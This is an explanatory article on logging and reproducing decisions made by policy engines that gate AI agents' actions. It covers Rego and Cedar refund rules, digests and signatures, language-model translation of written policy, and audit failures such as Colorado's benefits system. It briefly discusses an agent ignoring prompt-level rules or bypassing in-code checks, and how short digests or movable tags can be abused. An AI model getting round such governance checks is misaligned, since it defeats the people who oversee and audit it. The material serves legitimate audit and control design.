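# Binding AI governance decisions to exact policy versions

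## What it takes to reproduce an automated decision

Binding a decision to a policy version means storing enough information with the decision that someone else can later find the rules behind it, rerun them and compare the results. This is needed more now that there are AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action and carries it out through tools such as a payment system or a database. An automated gate is software that allows, denies or escalates such an action before it happens. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made one generally available on 3 March 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), it intercepts traffic between an agent and its tools and checks each request against a set of rules before letting it through.

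A company could instead write its rules into the agent's instructions. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that this only lowers the odds of a violation, because nothing stops an agent that ignores the instruction. They also argue that nobody can audit or update checks inside the agent's own code separately from the agent, and that an agent able to write code might bypass them. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, but its point about auditing hardly needs them, since an auditor has no fixed procedure to rerun when a language model interprets a rule afresh each time.

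### A refund rule in two languages

Suppose a company's managers have approved a written policy that lets an AI customer-support agent refund up to $500 without a manager. Policy-as-code means expressing such a policy as rules in a machine-readable language, which engineers test and keep under version control like other software. A spending limit is among the easy cases, but how much of an organisation's policy can be expressed this way is an open question. The ODI, a non-profit that works on trust in data, began a project on it in September 2026. Its *Machine-readable governance* gives purpose limitation (using data only for the purpose for which it was collected) as one rule the project will try to express.

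A policy engine is the program that evaluates coded rules against a request and returns a decision. Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is a widely applicable open-source engine whose rules people write in a language called Rego. The refund rule in Rego could look like this:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "refund"
    input.agent in data.support_agents
    input.amount <= 500
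}
```

The `package` line sets the rule's path, so other software can query it as `data.refunds.allow`. The `default` line sets the answer to false when no `allow` rule succeeds. Without it, the answer for a refund that failed the test would be undefined, which is different from false in Rego. The block after `allow if` makes the answer true when every line inside the braces holds, and a second `allow if` block would add another way to get true. `input` is the request, and `data` is information the engine already holds, here a list of the agents that work in support. The last line sets the limit. If a request has no amount, that line is undefined, the block fails and the default applies.

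Cedar is an open-source language that AWS developed for the same purpose:

```
permit (
    principal in Group::"support_agents",
    action == Action::"refund",
    resource
)
when { context.amount <= 500 };
```

`permit` is the effect; the alternative is `forbid`. The parentheses hold the scope, which Cedar's grammar requires to cover the principal (who is acting), the action and the resource (the thing acted on). A bare `resource` matches any resource. The `when` clause adds the condition on the amount, and a semicolon ends the policy. The policy needs no default line because Cedar denies any request that no policy permits. One matching `forbid` overrides any number of permits.

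OPA can keep the list of support agents in memory between requests, whereas the application that calls Cedar must supply group memberships and other relevant details each time, according to Cedar's documentation. Cedar returns allow or deny and names the policies that determined the answer, while OPA can return any structured value, including "escalate". With either engine, the calling software has to act on the answer, so an "allow" in the engine's log is evidence of a decision but doesn't show that any money moved.

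### The inputs to a decision

The decision depends on five things:

d = E(P, D, x, n)

| Symbol | Meaning | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| d | the decision | allow or deny |
| E | the policy engine, in a particular version and configuration | the OPA release on the server |
| P | the rule files | the Rego text above |
| D | reference data | the list of support agents |
| x | the request | agent, action and amount |
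| n | answers from clocks or outside services during evaluation | none, unless someone adds, say, a fraud check |

The central claim is that a record that omits any of the five may not reproduce the decision. This assumes that the engine is deterministic, meaning that the same five always give the same d. That assumption may not hold when a language model acts as the judge.

D, x and n are divided by how information reaches the engine. Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy* separates data that OPA loads ahead of time, data that the caller sends with the query, and data that a rule fetches during evaluation, for instance with the function `http.send`. Clocks and random numbers belong with the fetched data. The source code of another Rego evaluator, *regorus 0.1.0-alpha.1* on Docs.rs, marks four functions whose results it must cache because a later call could return something different. They return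 the current time, a random integer, a random identifier and a description of the running engine.

For agents, D or x may also have to include the agent's earlier steps. Kaptein and colleagues treat a policy as a deterministic function of the agent's identity, its steps so far, the action it proposes and the state of the organisation. (Their function returns a probability of violation, whereas the gate here returns a decision.) They include the earlier steps because a database read and an email may each be harmless, but the read followed by the email leaks data. AWS documents a rule of this type, which lets an agent transfer funds only to an account that it looked up within the past hour of the same session. Reproducing the "allow" therefore requires a record of the lookup as well as the transfer request and the rule.

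The engine version is the easiest of the five to leave out, because people expect a new release to treat old rules as the last one did. In March 2026, OPA's maintainers withdrew a change from the previous version because of "unexpected lookup failures for some users" (NewReleases, *open-policy-agent/opa v1.14.1*). The change affected the rule index, which lets the engine skip rules that cannot match. According to the release notes, the new index would return a rule with a condition such as `input.role in {"admin", "user"}` only for those two roles. If an index wrongly skipped an `allow` rule, the default "deny" would stay in force, even with no change to P, D or x. The notes do not specify which decisions, if any, came out differently, so this is evidence of a risk more than of a known wrong decision.

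Some changes in a rule's meaning are visible in the rule files, while others depend on the configuration. According to NewReleases, a May 2026 release of Open Policy Agent (OPA) corrected the behaviour of the word `not`, but only in files that import the new version. OPA's *Bundles* describes a configuration field that specifies which generation of Rego syntax a set of files uses; if the field is missing, a start-up option on the server can determine this. A record of E therefore needs the relevant settings as well as the release number.

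### The $800 refund

On Tuesday at 14:00, the company's engineers raise the coded limit from $500 to $1,000 and publish a new policy bundle, the package of rule files and reference data that each engine downloads. Two servers run the gate. At 14:03, the agent asks one of them to approve an $800 refund, and the server allows it. The other server still has the old rule and would have denied the request.

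Copies of OPA can run different policy versions for a time even in normal operation, because they check for new bundles at intervals. According to the documentation, OPA guarantees only that copies become consistent eventually. The sample configuration waits 10 to 20 seconds between checks, so a three-minute gap would suggest a longer interval, a lost connection or a bundle that failed verification. If verification fails, OPA reports the error and keeps running the bundle it already has.

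Months later an auditor asks why the agent could refund $800 without a manager. The log contains one line: "allow, refund policy v3".

The auditor cannot tell from this line what limit applied. "v3" is a version label that people can reassign. It may refer to the $500 rule, the $1,000 rule, or both if an engineer edited the file without changing the label. The line also omits the server, the time, the amount in the request, the list of support agents at that moment and the engine version. It doesn't show whether someone with authority had raised the limit in the written policy or whether it had been raised only in the code.

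She could try to work backwards. The payment ledger shows $800, the old rule denies $800, so the new rule must have applied. That is a reasonable guess, but it takes for granted that the engine received the same figure as the ledger and that no other rule, perhaps one for valued customers, allowed the refund. For a $300 refund on the same afternoon even the guess fails. Writing P₅₀₀ and P₁₀₀₀ for the two sets of rules, and x₃₀₀ for that request:

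E(P₅₀₀, D, x₃₀₀, n) = E(P₁₀₀₀, D, x₃₀₀, n) = allow

The result is the same either way, so it carries no information about which rules produced it.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) can store much more than this log did. The sample event in OPA's *Decision Logs* includes the engine's version, the bundle's revision, the request, the result and a timestamp. An optional field stores the values returned by functions such as `http.send` for use in "decision replay". Those fields cover most of the formula. However, the bundle's publisher supplies the revision string, which could be a fingerprint of the source files or just a label such as "v3".

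### Three separate questions

To explain a decision, the auditor needs separate answers to three questions: which rules did the gate apply, do those rules give the same result when applied again, and do they match the written policy?

Identifying the rules requires a name that nobody can move from one file to another, and a cryptographic hash provides one. A hash function computes a short string of fixed length from the bytes of a file of any length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters. Anyone who runs it on the same bytes gets the same string. Changing 500 to 1000 in the refund rule gives a string with no visible relation to the old one. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible strings, but finding a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The choice of function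 matters because OPA also accepts MD5 and SHA-1, older functions for which researchers have constructed such pairs.

A policy digest is a hash computed from the policy file's bytes. If the log included the digest, the auditor could hash the $500 file and the $1,000 file and see which one matches. She could not rebuild a lost file from its digest, so the company has to keep the files too.

A publisher can add a digital signature to show who issued the rules, which a digest alone does not show. The publisher computes the signature from a file's hash and a private key that it keeps secret, and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made with that private key and that the file has not been altered since. In a signed OPA bundle, the signature covers a list of the files and their hashes. OPA activates a new bundle only after it verifies the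 signature, confirms that the bundle contains exactly the listed files, and checks each file's hash against the list.

The signature shows only that a holder of the private key signed those bytes, not that the limit was right or that a particular server was using the bundle at 14:03. Both servers could have been running properly signed bundles that afternoon, one old and one new. OPA's format has a field for the signing time, but the engine does not use it in verification.

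To reproduce a decision, an auditor replays it by evaluating the old request under the recorded rules and inputs. Replay can fail even when the auditor knows exactly which rules applied. If the refund rule had consulted an outside fraud service and the log had not kept the score, a new query months later might return a different score and turn the "allow" into a "deny". That mismatch would not prove the original decision wrong. A match is also limited evidence, because two different sets of rules can give the same result for a request, as the $300 refund shows. When the rules are known and the replay succeeds, the auditor has much of what scholars of algorithmic accountability call procedural regularity, roughly the consistent application of rules fixed in advance.

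Hashing and replay cannot show whether a policy's code matches its written requirement. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the requirement for a refund tool is "$500 or less", but the Cedar rule is `context.input.amount < 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 meets the requirement and is still denied. The rule's digest would match on every server, and every replay would return the same denial. Ordinary tests can miss this kind of error too. AWS's tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets a limit of "under" $1,000 and tests it with requests for $500 and $2,000. The tutorial's code matches its prose, but both tests would give the same results if the code used `<=` instead of `<`. Because the tool accepts only whole dollars, only a request for exactly $1,000 would reveal that mistake.

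## Turning a written policy into executable rules

The Cedar rule that denies a refund of exactly $500 contains a translation error, a difference in meaning between the written policy and the coded rules. Translation errors enter before anyone hashes or signs a file, so a digest fixes them in place along with everything else. (Changes that people make after approval are a separate problem.)

To code a written policy, an engineer works out who may do what, to which things and under what conditions. She then matches each of these to a field in the request or the reference data, and chooses a default decision for requests that no rule covers. The one-sentence refund policy leaves several questions open. Does "support agent" include a second agent that the first one calls for help? Is store credit a refund? Does the $500 limit apply to one refund, one order or one customer? An employee could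 ask a manager about an odd case, but a policy engine returns a decision immediately. The engineer therefore has to settle these questions in advance, because the code will produce a decision even in cases she overlooked.

### Two faulty codings of the refund rule

Suppose she repeats the slip in AWS's Cedar rule and ends the Rego rule with `input.amount < 500`. Changing that line to `input.amount <= 500` corrects the boundary. The rule still looks at one refund at a time, though, so an agent can pay back $800 on a single order as two refunds of $400. If the managers meant $500 per order, the last line has to include what the company has already refunded:

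```
    input.amount + input.refunded_on_order <= 500
```

| Request | What the managers meant | `< 500` | `<= 500` | Total per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $499 | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| $500 | allow | **deny** | allow | allow |
| $501 | deny | deny | deny | deny |
| $400, after an earlier $400 on the same order | deny | **allow** | **allow** | deny |

The third version gets `refunded_on_order` from the payment system. If the agent sends two requests at the same moment, both may arrive with a total of zero, and the gate would allow both. The payment system also determines whether a cancelled refund counts towards the total. That rule is now part of the policy, but it is implemented in other software, so a digest of the rule file doesn't cover it.

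All three versions also fail to distinguish refunds that need a manager from refunds that are never allowed. The written policy sends refunds above $500 to a manager, but the rule returns false to the calling software, just as it does for an agent that isn't allowed to make refunds at all.

### Colorado's benefits system

Exceptions are easy to leave out because a rule looks complete without them. The legal scholar Danielle Citron gives an example from American food stamps in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Federal law limited unemployed adults without children to three months of benefits, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. Citron warns that a programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and omit the exceptions.

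Citron's main example is a computer system that Colorado launched in September 2004 to decide who could get food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the policy into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. By April 2007, according to Citron, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that appeared in neither federal nor state law. Another denied it to pregnant women because they were "not in an approved facility". The system also wrongly gave food stamps to college students who did not work the 20 hours a week that federal law required.

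The figure of 900 is reasonably well supported. Citron takes it from the state's release notes, which list corrections to the decision tables, so it presumably leaves out mistakes nobody had found. In a May 2005 review, the consultancy Deloitte had already counted 175 distinct defects in the Medicaid table alone.

It is harder to tell how much of the harm came from wrong rules. Citron reports hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and benefit calculations, and cites a newspaper's figure of up to 11,000 errors a month. Over 32 months that would make at most about 350,000, which is consistent with her total. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9% before the launch to 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. But these figures also include errors from wrong data and other mistakes, and the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each decision that would let anyone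 separate them. The Georgetown Center on Poverty and Inequality (2026) reports that Colorado repaid the federal government $9.4 million in 2008 for errors in processing food aid, but that sum can't be attributed to wrong rules alone either.

EDS had not tested the coded rules against the policy, and the state piloted the system in a few counties for only 20 days. County workers reviewed the computer's results and issued the final decisions, but the errors got through. Citron attributes this partly to automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer instead of looking for evidence against it. Workers who noticed a wrong rule sometimes entered fictitious data to get the right result, so replaying such a case would reproduce the decision from false inputs.

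If every decision record had included a digest of the decision tables, Colorado could have listed everyone whose case it had decided under the wrong cancer rule, once a comparison with the law had revealed the mistake. Newspapers reported the problem in May 2005, and programmers corrected it in March 2007.

Few of these errors seem to have been deliberate. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) attributes the wrong rules in automated benefits systems more often to mistake or inattention. Colorado still uses the system, and the Colorado Center on Law and Policy called for an overhaul in *Reform the Colorado Benefits Management System* (December 2025).

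### What a rule language can express

Some meaning is lost because the rule language cannot express it. Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, measured how often this happens with a prototype that filters an agent's options by policy and selects one, using 49 policies from the Gatekeeper library. Gatekeeper uses OPA to check changes to Kubernetes, a system for running packaged programs called containers.

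A rule in Brain API's original language compared one field with one fixed value, as in `amount <= 500`. Such rules could express 3 of the 49 policies. Most of the others apply a condition to every item in a list, for instance that every container's image (the file from which it starts) must come from an approved source. Chernov added quantification, the ability to write "all" or "any" over a list, and some ways of matching values, which raised coverage to 28. The remaining 21 need counting, sums or general text patterns. The language also could not express the refund limit per order unless other software calculated the total first. Gatekeeper's own policies are written in Rego, so this is a limit of Brain API's language and not of policy-as-code in general.

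The first translation was wrong even where the language seemed adequate. Gatekeeper's library includes sample requests, each with an expected verdict. Brain API returned the expected verdict for 37 of the 42 requests that Chernov could encode, and the other five all involved exemptions. For example, the policies deny a container with special powers over its host machine unless that container's image is on an exempt list. Brain API could check for the powers and for the exemption, but it could not require both checks to apply to the same container. After Chernov added a way to do this, all 42 verdicts matched, 19 to admit and 23 to deny. Chernov had written the encodings but not the expected verdicts, and thinks inspection would not have found the defect.

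Cedar's published examples revealed a worse error before Chernov ran any requests. Unlike Cedar, Brain API allowed everything that no rule denied, so an "allow" rule had no effect. A translated Cedar policy would therefore have allowed every request that its `forbid` statements did not match. Gatekeeper could not reveal this error because it also allows requests by default.

With the default corrected, Brain API could still express only 8 of 35 conditions in the Cedar examples. It could not express 24 of the others because they compare two things in the request, such as a document's owner and the person asking for it. Chernov then ran 81 requests through the part of one example that Brain API could express, and 78 results matched Cedar's. Denying every request would have produced 71 matches, so the results for requests that Cedar allows are more informative. Brain API allowed 7 of those 10,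 and the other three depended on time limits it could not express. It allowed no requests that Cedar denied.

### Language models as translators

Writing rules by hand is slow, so several research groups have tried using language models instead. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns English statements into Rego. A model extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose from each statement and uses them to write a rule. A compiler checks the syntax, a linter checks for bad style and common mistakes, and the pipeline generates tests. The pipeline accepted 389 of 485 access-control statements from a research dataset as policies, and its rules for 371 of those compiled.

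Each rule then had a positive test, a request it should allow, and a negative test, a request it should deny. The pass rates were 82.2% on positive tests and 98.9% on negative tests. The negative pass rate is less impressive than it looks, because a rule that denies everything passes every negative test. When a fixed procedure wrote the tests instead of the model, the positive pass rate dropped to 62.1%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures on positive tests to the tests themselves. If they are right, the positive pass rate depends on how well the tests are written as well as on the rules.

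The tests also come from the same extracted parts as the rules. If the model misses the words "for their own team", both the rule and its tests will omit them, and the rule will pass. The paper identifies this risk of correlated errors and describes a plan to separate the writing of tests from the writing of rules.

In a second paper, *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) compared a more developed pipeline with a single prompt that asked for Rego directly. Both used Anthropic's Claude on 372 statements from the same dataset. A policy counted as correct only if it compiled, satisfied the linter and passed both the positive and the negative test.

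| | Single prompt | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Statements attempted, of 372 | 77 | 206 |
| Passed all four checks, share of all 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Passed all four checks, share of the 77 that both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |

Most of the threefold difference comes from statements for which the single prompt returned no code. Where the pipeline and the single prompt both produced a rule, the gap is 17 percentage points. The pipeline rejected 166 statements for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, although the dataset's annotations supply all three.

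The paper also lists errors that the compiler doesn't catch. A rule may drop a condition, or give every nurse a permission that the policy reserves for the assigned nurse. It may lack a default. A prohibition may also be translated as `default allow := false` with no active `deny` rule. Such a file denies everything on its own, but if another rule allows a request, there is no `deny` rule to block it. The single prompt produced a proper `deny` rule for 3 of 8 prohibitions and the pipeline for 7 of 8, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

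Passing all four checks is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the pipeline repairs its own tests. If a positive test lacks a field that the rule requires, the software copies the required value from the rule into the test. For example, if the refund rule wrongly included `input.region == "EU"`, the repair would add "EU" to the test request and the rule would pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy say that their measure does not establish that a rule fully matches the policy's intent.

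Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026), in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, checked meaning more directly. They used 714 sentences from requirements documents for health-record, course-registration and conference systems. A language model filled in a fixed template for each sentence, and ordinary software compiled the templates into rules for an access-control standard from NIST, the US standards institute. With help from a language model, the researchers then compared the outputs of several systems with the source sentences, without seeing which system had produced each one. They judged 95.7% of their new system's outputs faithful, against 90.2% for their previous system and 83.9% for another group's method. "Faithful" allowed for minor problems, such as a slightly too general name, and 77.0% had no problems. The outputs were judged in a single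 pass, so other people might judge some of them differently.

Two of their results show that a valid format or a clean test run can be weak evidence that the rules are correct. Forcing the model to stay within the template raised the share of outputs that compiled from 95.5% to 100%, but the share that exactly matched a human annotator's rules rose only from 44.1% to 44.5%.

They also loaded the rules into NIST's reference engine, which gave the expected answer to all 390 test requests. The engine cannot check conditions such as "after registration closes", so this version granted 98 of its 715 permissions at all times, even when the policy didn't allow them. A stricter version that omitted those permissions denied 23 requests that the first had granted, yet it also gave the expected answer to all 390. This was possible because the expected answers were derived from each version's compiled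 rules. As the authors point out, the test shows that the engine enforces those rules as written, but not whether the rules are correct.

### Checking rules against the written policy

A translation error is easier to find if each rule carries the identifier of the clause it came from. Habib and colleagues' compiler attaches the source sentence's identifier to every rule, so a reviewer who doubts a rule knows which sentence to reread. The identifiers can also reveal clauses that have no rule. Colorado's tables lacked such identifiers. The system asked applicants whether they were beggars, and Citron could not establish whether the question came from programmers or officials, because she found no notes on how the programmers had built the tables.

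Back-translation uses these links to check meaning. In Habib and colleagues' version, software writes each rule as a plain English sentence, and a separate language-model call checks whether the source sentence states that rule. Five simpler checks look for common misreadings. Together they sent 75 of the 714 sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 that contained errors. Three of the five missed errors were rules that had lost a condition. Habib and colleagues also planted 650 errors in other rules, and the language-model check found 94.6% of them.

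The faulty refund rules show where back-translation helps. The version with `< 500` would come back as "a support agent may refund less than $500", which a reader can compare with "up to $500". The version with `<= 500` would come back as "a support agent may refund up to $500". That agrees with the written policy almost word for word, so the check would miss the problem of split refunds. (Habib and colleagues' own template could handle neither, because it cannot express quantities.)

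Only someone who knows what the policy is for can say what should happen to the second $400. Citron proposes that independent policy experts write test cases, including complex and unusual ones, with expected outcomes, and that agencies run them before launch, during implementation and whenever the policy changes. For the refund rule, the managers who own the policy could write the tests, starting with the four requests in the refund table. To fill in the expected outcome for the split refund, they would have to decide what the limit covers. Such tests find only the errors their writers think to look for, but they don't repeat the programmer's misreading. Verdicts written by someone else revealed Brain API's exemption error.

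Another approach is to give the policy itself more structure. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file that would accompany each deployed agent. The file refers to the applicable laws and internal policies, and each of its rules has an identifier, subject, action, resource, condition and effect. The effect can be "allow", "deny" or "require escalation", for example to a manager. An exception needs an approver, a justification and a time limit.

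A validator checks a card's form and consistency, such as whether required fields are present and whether the expiry date precedes the start date. A card can pass even if its rules leave gaps or overlap. Mavračić's card for a bank's payment agent allows low-risk payments of up to 2,000 to known payees and escalates payments of 1,000 or more to new ones. None of the three rules printed in the paper covers a low-risk payment of 500 to a new payee, and a payment with a location mismatch can match both the "allow" rule and the "escalate" rule. The full card may settle these cases, but the validator's listed checks would not show whether it does.

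Rules about an agent's whole sequence of steps are harder to write, because the author has to consider the sequence of events as well as single requests. Kaptein and colleagues suggest a library of templates. A compliance officer would choose one, such as "this type of action needs prior approval", and fill in the agents and actions it applies to, without programming. The engine could keep a few running values, such as the number of steps so far and the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, instead of rereading the agent's history each time. A refund limit per order could be enforced this way, with a running total for each order.

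Templates can contain translation errors too, and every rule made from a faulty template will have the same errors. In Kaptein and colleagues' example of an approval rule, a high-risk agent may take an external action if a human-approval step appears earlier in its path. Read literally, this rule would let one approval cover every later email. A company that wants a manager to approve each email would have to tie each approval to a specific message.

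Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule in flag-only mode first, where the engine records what it would have done but does not intervene. The company could test the per-order limit this way for a week and review the refunds the limit would have blocked. Refunds that the rule wrongly allows would not be flagged, so someone would also have to check a sample of the unflagged refunds.

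## Identifying a policy by its content

Even if the refund rule matches the written policy exactly, the auditor can't tell which file "v3" referred to when it was logged. If people can reassign a label, it may point to a different file by the time anyone looks it up.

Trivy is a program that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many projects run it automatically through a component called trivy-action, which they select by a version tag such as 0.28.0. In March 2026, someone used a compromised credential to redirect 75 of the component's 76 tags to code that stole secrets and then ran the usual scan, according to a report relayed in *Trivy github actions repo compromised, infostealer added* (Coopersmith, 2026). Mondoo's copy of the security advisory, *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23* (2026), counts 76 of 77 tags and gives a duration of about 12 hours. A log entry from those hours that contains only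 the tag can't show whether a project ran the real component or the malicious one. The scan results probably looked normal either way.

The Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* advises open-source projects to select such components by full commit hash instead. Git, the version-control system, computes this hash from the files and their history, so nobody can point it at other content. A commit message doesn't give this protection because anyone can copy it. According to the security company StepSecurity, the attackers reused another commit's message in a companion component, setup-trivy, but their commit had a different hash.

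### What the revision field contains

Open Policy Agent (OPA) identifies the policy in its decision log by the bundle's name and revision. The revision is a string in the bundle's optional manifest file. OPA's formal definition of that file, *OPA Bundle Manifest*, requires only that the revision be text. In the documentation's example, it "happens to be" a Git commit hash.

The publisher sets a bundle's revision string with the build command's `--revision` option. According to Open Policy Agent's *CLI Reference*, this option also replaces the revision of an existing bundle. *Build & Package Policy*, a guide from the research institute Diamond Light Source, tells staff to supply the version this way. The documentation does not describe any check that a new set of rules has a new revision.

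A revision can look like a hash without being one. The sample log entry from Open Policy Agent has the revision `W3sibCI6InN5cy9jYXRhbG9nIiwicyI6NDA3MX1d`, which is base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) for `[{"l":"sys/catalog","s":4071}]`. Neither the name nor the number in it depends on the text of the rules.

Reference data can also change without a change in revision. OPA accepts small updates, called delta bundles, that change data but not rules. The publisher doesn't have to give such an update a new revision. If the company used a delta bundle to remove an agent from the list of support agents, log entries from before and after the removal could show the same revision.

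OPA can also download bundles from a container registry, a server that stores packaged software. The documentation's sample configuration selects the tag 1.0.0 and describes it as pinned. But if someone replaces the content behind that tag, OPA downloads and activates the new content.

In December 2023, Styra added an eight-character digest to the decision logs in its management software for OPA (Styra, 2023). The digest was a hash of the revision string, not of the rules, so if an engineer changed the refund limit and left the revision at "v3", the digest would stay the same. Styra's software built the bundles itself and may have given each one a new revision, but the digest couldn't be used to confirm that. The software did compute a separate digest of each bundle's contents and displayed it on the deployments page.

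### Computing a policy digest

To use a digest as evidence, an auditor must know exactly which bytes went into it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) specifies a method that lets someone who has never dealt with the company recompute the digest from published files. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a working document posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. It isn't a standard, and this version expires in March 2027.

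The method has four steps:

1. Hash each policy file's exact bytes with SHA-256.
2. List the files' names and hashes, sorted by name.
3. Add the name of the method and the name of the policy engine, and write everything in canonical form.
4. Hash the resulting text with SHA-256.

A canonical form is a single agreed way to write data as bytes, so that equal data always gives equal hashes. The draft's list is in JSON, a common text format that lets the order of fields and the spacing vary, so two programs could write the same list differently and get different hashes. Farley uses a published scheme called JCS, which sorts the fields and removes the optional spaces.

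Suppose a policy has two tiny files. `one.cedar` contains the letters `ab` and `two.cedar` contains the letter `c`. (Real files would contain rules.) Their SHA-256 hashes begin with fb8e20fc and 2e7d2c03. With the hashes cut short for legibility, the list in canonical form is:

```
{"construction":"acta-policy-digest-v1","engine":"cedar","files":[{"name":"one.cedar","sha256":"fb8e20fc…"},{"name":"two.cedar","sha256":"2e7d2c03…"}]}
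```

The policy digest is the hash of this line, written with the full hashes, with "sha256:" in front.

Farley forbids the simpler method of joining the files and hashing the result. Joining `ab` and `c` gives `abc`, and so does joining `a` and `bc`, so two different sets of files would have the same digest. In Farley's method, the first hash in the list is fb8e20fc… for `ab` and ca978112… for `a`, so the digests differ.

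Joining a policy's files into one text could hide a change in permissions. Suppose one file lists the agents that may refund up to $500 and the next lists the agents with no limit. If someone moved the last name in the first file to the top of the second, that agent could refund any amount, but the joined text would stay the same. A separator between the files doesn't solve the problem, because a file can contain the separator too.

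Farley's method hashes exact bytes, so fixing a typo in a comment changes the digest even though every decision stays the same. For bundle signatures, OPA also hashes Rego files byte by byte, but it parses JSON and YAML data files and sorts their fields before hashing, so spacing in those files has no effect.

A canonical form that hides a real difference is worse than one that leaves a needless difference, which an auditor can resolve by comparing files for a few minutes. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes a flaw of the first kind in an earlier version of KYA, an open-source governance system for agents. In its evidence log, that version gave a date the same hash as the same date written as text, so an attacker could swap one for the other without detection. Quadri fixed this by including the type of such values in the hashed data.

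Two programs can also produce different hashes because one omits a field that has no value and the other writes it as `null`. Farley's draft therefore requires programs to omit several fields when those fields have no value.

### Shortened digests

A full SHA-256 digest has 64 characters, so software often shortens it. Styra used 8, and Farley's software used 16 until version 0.10.0. Whether a short digest is safe depends on how many files it has to distinguish and whether anyone is trying to make two files with the same short digest.

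Let N be the number of possible digests and n the number of different files. There are about n²/2 pairs of files, and each pair has a 1/N chance of matching. The chance that no pair matches is about e^(−n²/2N). This falls to one half when

n ≈ 1.18 √N

Each character stands for 4 bits, so 8 characters give N = 2³².

| Characters | Possible digests | Files for an even chance of an accidental match | Attempts to match one existing file |
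|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4.3 billion | 77,000 | 4.3 billion |
| 16 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5.1 billion | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 64 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4.0 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |

One company's policy versions are unlikely to share a digest by accident. With 1,000 versions and 8-character digests, the chance that any two match is about 1 in 8,600.

Deliberate matches are much easier to produce. An engineer could write one refund rule with a limit of $500 and another with a limit of $50,000, then vary the spaces and comments in both until their short digests match. She could get the first file approved and install the second, and the digest in the log would match both. With 8 characters, she would need a little over 100,000 attempts for a 50% chance of a match, which takes a computer less than a second. With 16 characters, she would need about 7 billion attempts, which would take about 12 minutes at ten million attempts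 a second.

Matching the digest of a file that someone else wrote is harder than creating two files whose digests match, because only one of the files can vary. At 10 million attempts per second, it would take about 7 minutes to match 8 characters and 58,000 years to match 16, though specialised hardware is far faster. A screen can show a short digest for convenience, as long as the decision record contains all 64 characters.

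Farley recommends treating the old 16-character digests only as labels. They were short, and different engines constructed them differently, so an outsider could not count on recomputing them.

### What the digest has to cover

Farley's digest covers only the rule files and the engine's name. Of the other inputs, the request and any outside answers can differ for every decision, so they belong in the decision record. The reference data and the engine's version and configuration can stay the same for thousands of decisions, so a company can identify each once and cite it many times.

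The list in Farley's example contains "cedar" but no release number, so upgrading the engine leaves the digest unchanged. Yet a new release can affect how an engine finds rules, as OPA's withdrawn index change shows. OPA has a capabilities file for each release, listing the functions and language features that rules may use. The build command can check a policy against the file for a given release. Passing this check shows that the release supports what the rules use, but not that it will give the same answers as another release.

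If a company recorded separate digests for the rules, the data and the configuration, along with the engine's release number, an auditor could see which of them had changed. A single digest of the rules, data and configuration would change every time the list of support agents did, which might be daily, and the auditor couldn't tell from it whether the refund limit had changed too.

For an AI agent, the definition of the agent matters as well. KYA computes a SHA-256 hash from a fixed list of fields in that definition. Quadri's text gives their number as 18 but lists 19. They include:

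- the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) and the model
- the tools that the agent may and may not use
- the form of human oversight
- the other agents to which it may delegate work
- the roles that its users need
- the classes of data that it handles.

KYA leaves counters, timestamps and deployment details out of the hash, because they would give the same definition a different hash each time. It also stores every version of the definition under its own number. If a company returns from version 6 to version 5, KYA saves a copy of version 5 as version 7. Versions 5 and 7 have the same hash, so an auditor can tell that the definition is the same.

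If someone changes a field that isn't on the list, the hash stays the same and the record points to a definition that no longer describes the agent. For example, the list omits sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Unless the company stores that setting inside a listed field, an engineer could raise it without changing the hash. Quadri reports that the versioning functions passed their tests on four database systems, which is evidence that the software works but not that the list is complete.

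Quadri names three further changes that the hash misses. A provider may release a new checkpoint (a newly trained version) of the model, a tool may return different data, or the collection of documents that the agent searches may change. If the model field holds only a name, the hash stays the same when the model behind that name changes, which is the same problem as with the version label. A company that runs its own model can hash the model's files, but one that rents a model has to rely on the provider not to change it under the same name.

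### Git commits, container images and reproducible builds

Developers used content hashes to identify software long before anyone applied them to agents' decisions. A Git commit hash covers all the files in a project, along with the author, date, message and preceding commit. The hash identifies the rules exactly, but two commits with identical rules have different hashes if, say, their dates differ. The example revision in OPA's documentation has 40 characters, the length of a SHA-1 hash, so someone may be able to deliberately create different content with the same hash.

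A commit identifies the source files, but a server may run something else. With optimisation on, OPA's build command rewrites rules and removes parts of them to make them run faster. The output should give the same decisions, but its bytes differ, so an auditor who hashed the approved source would find no match with the files on the server.

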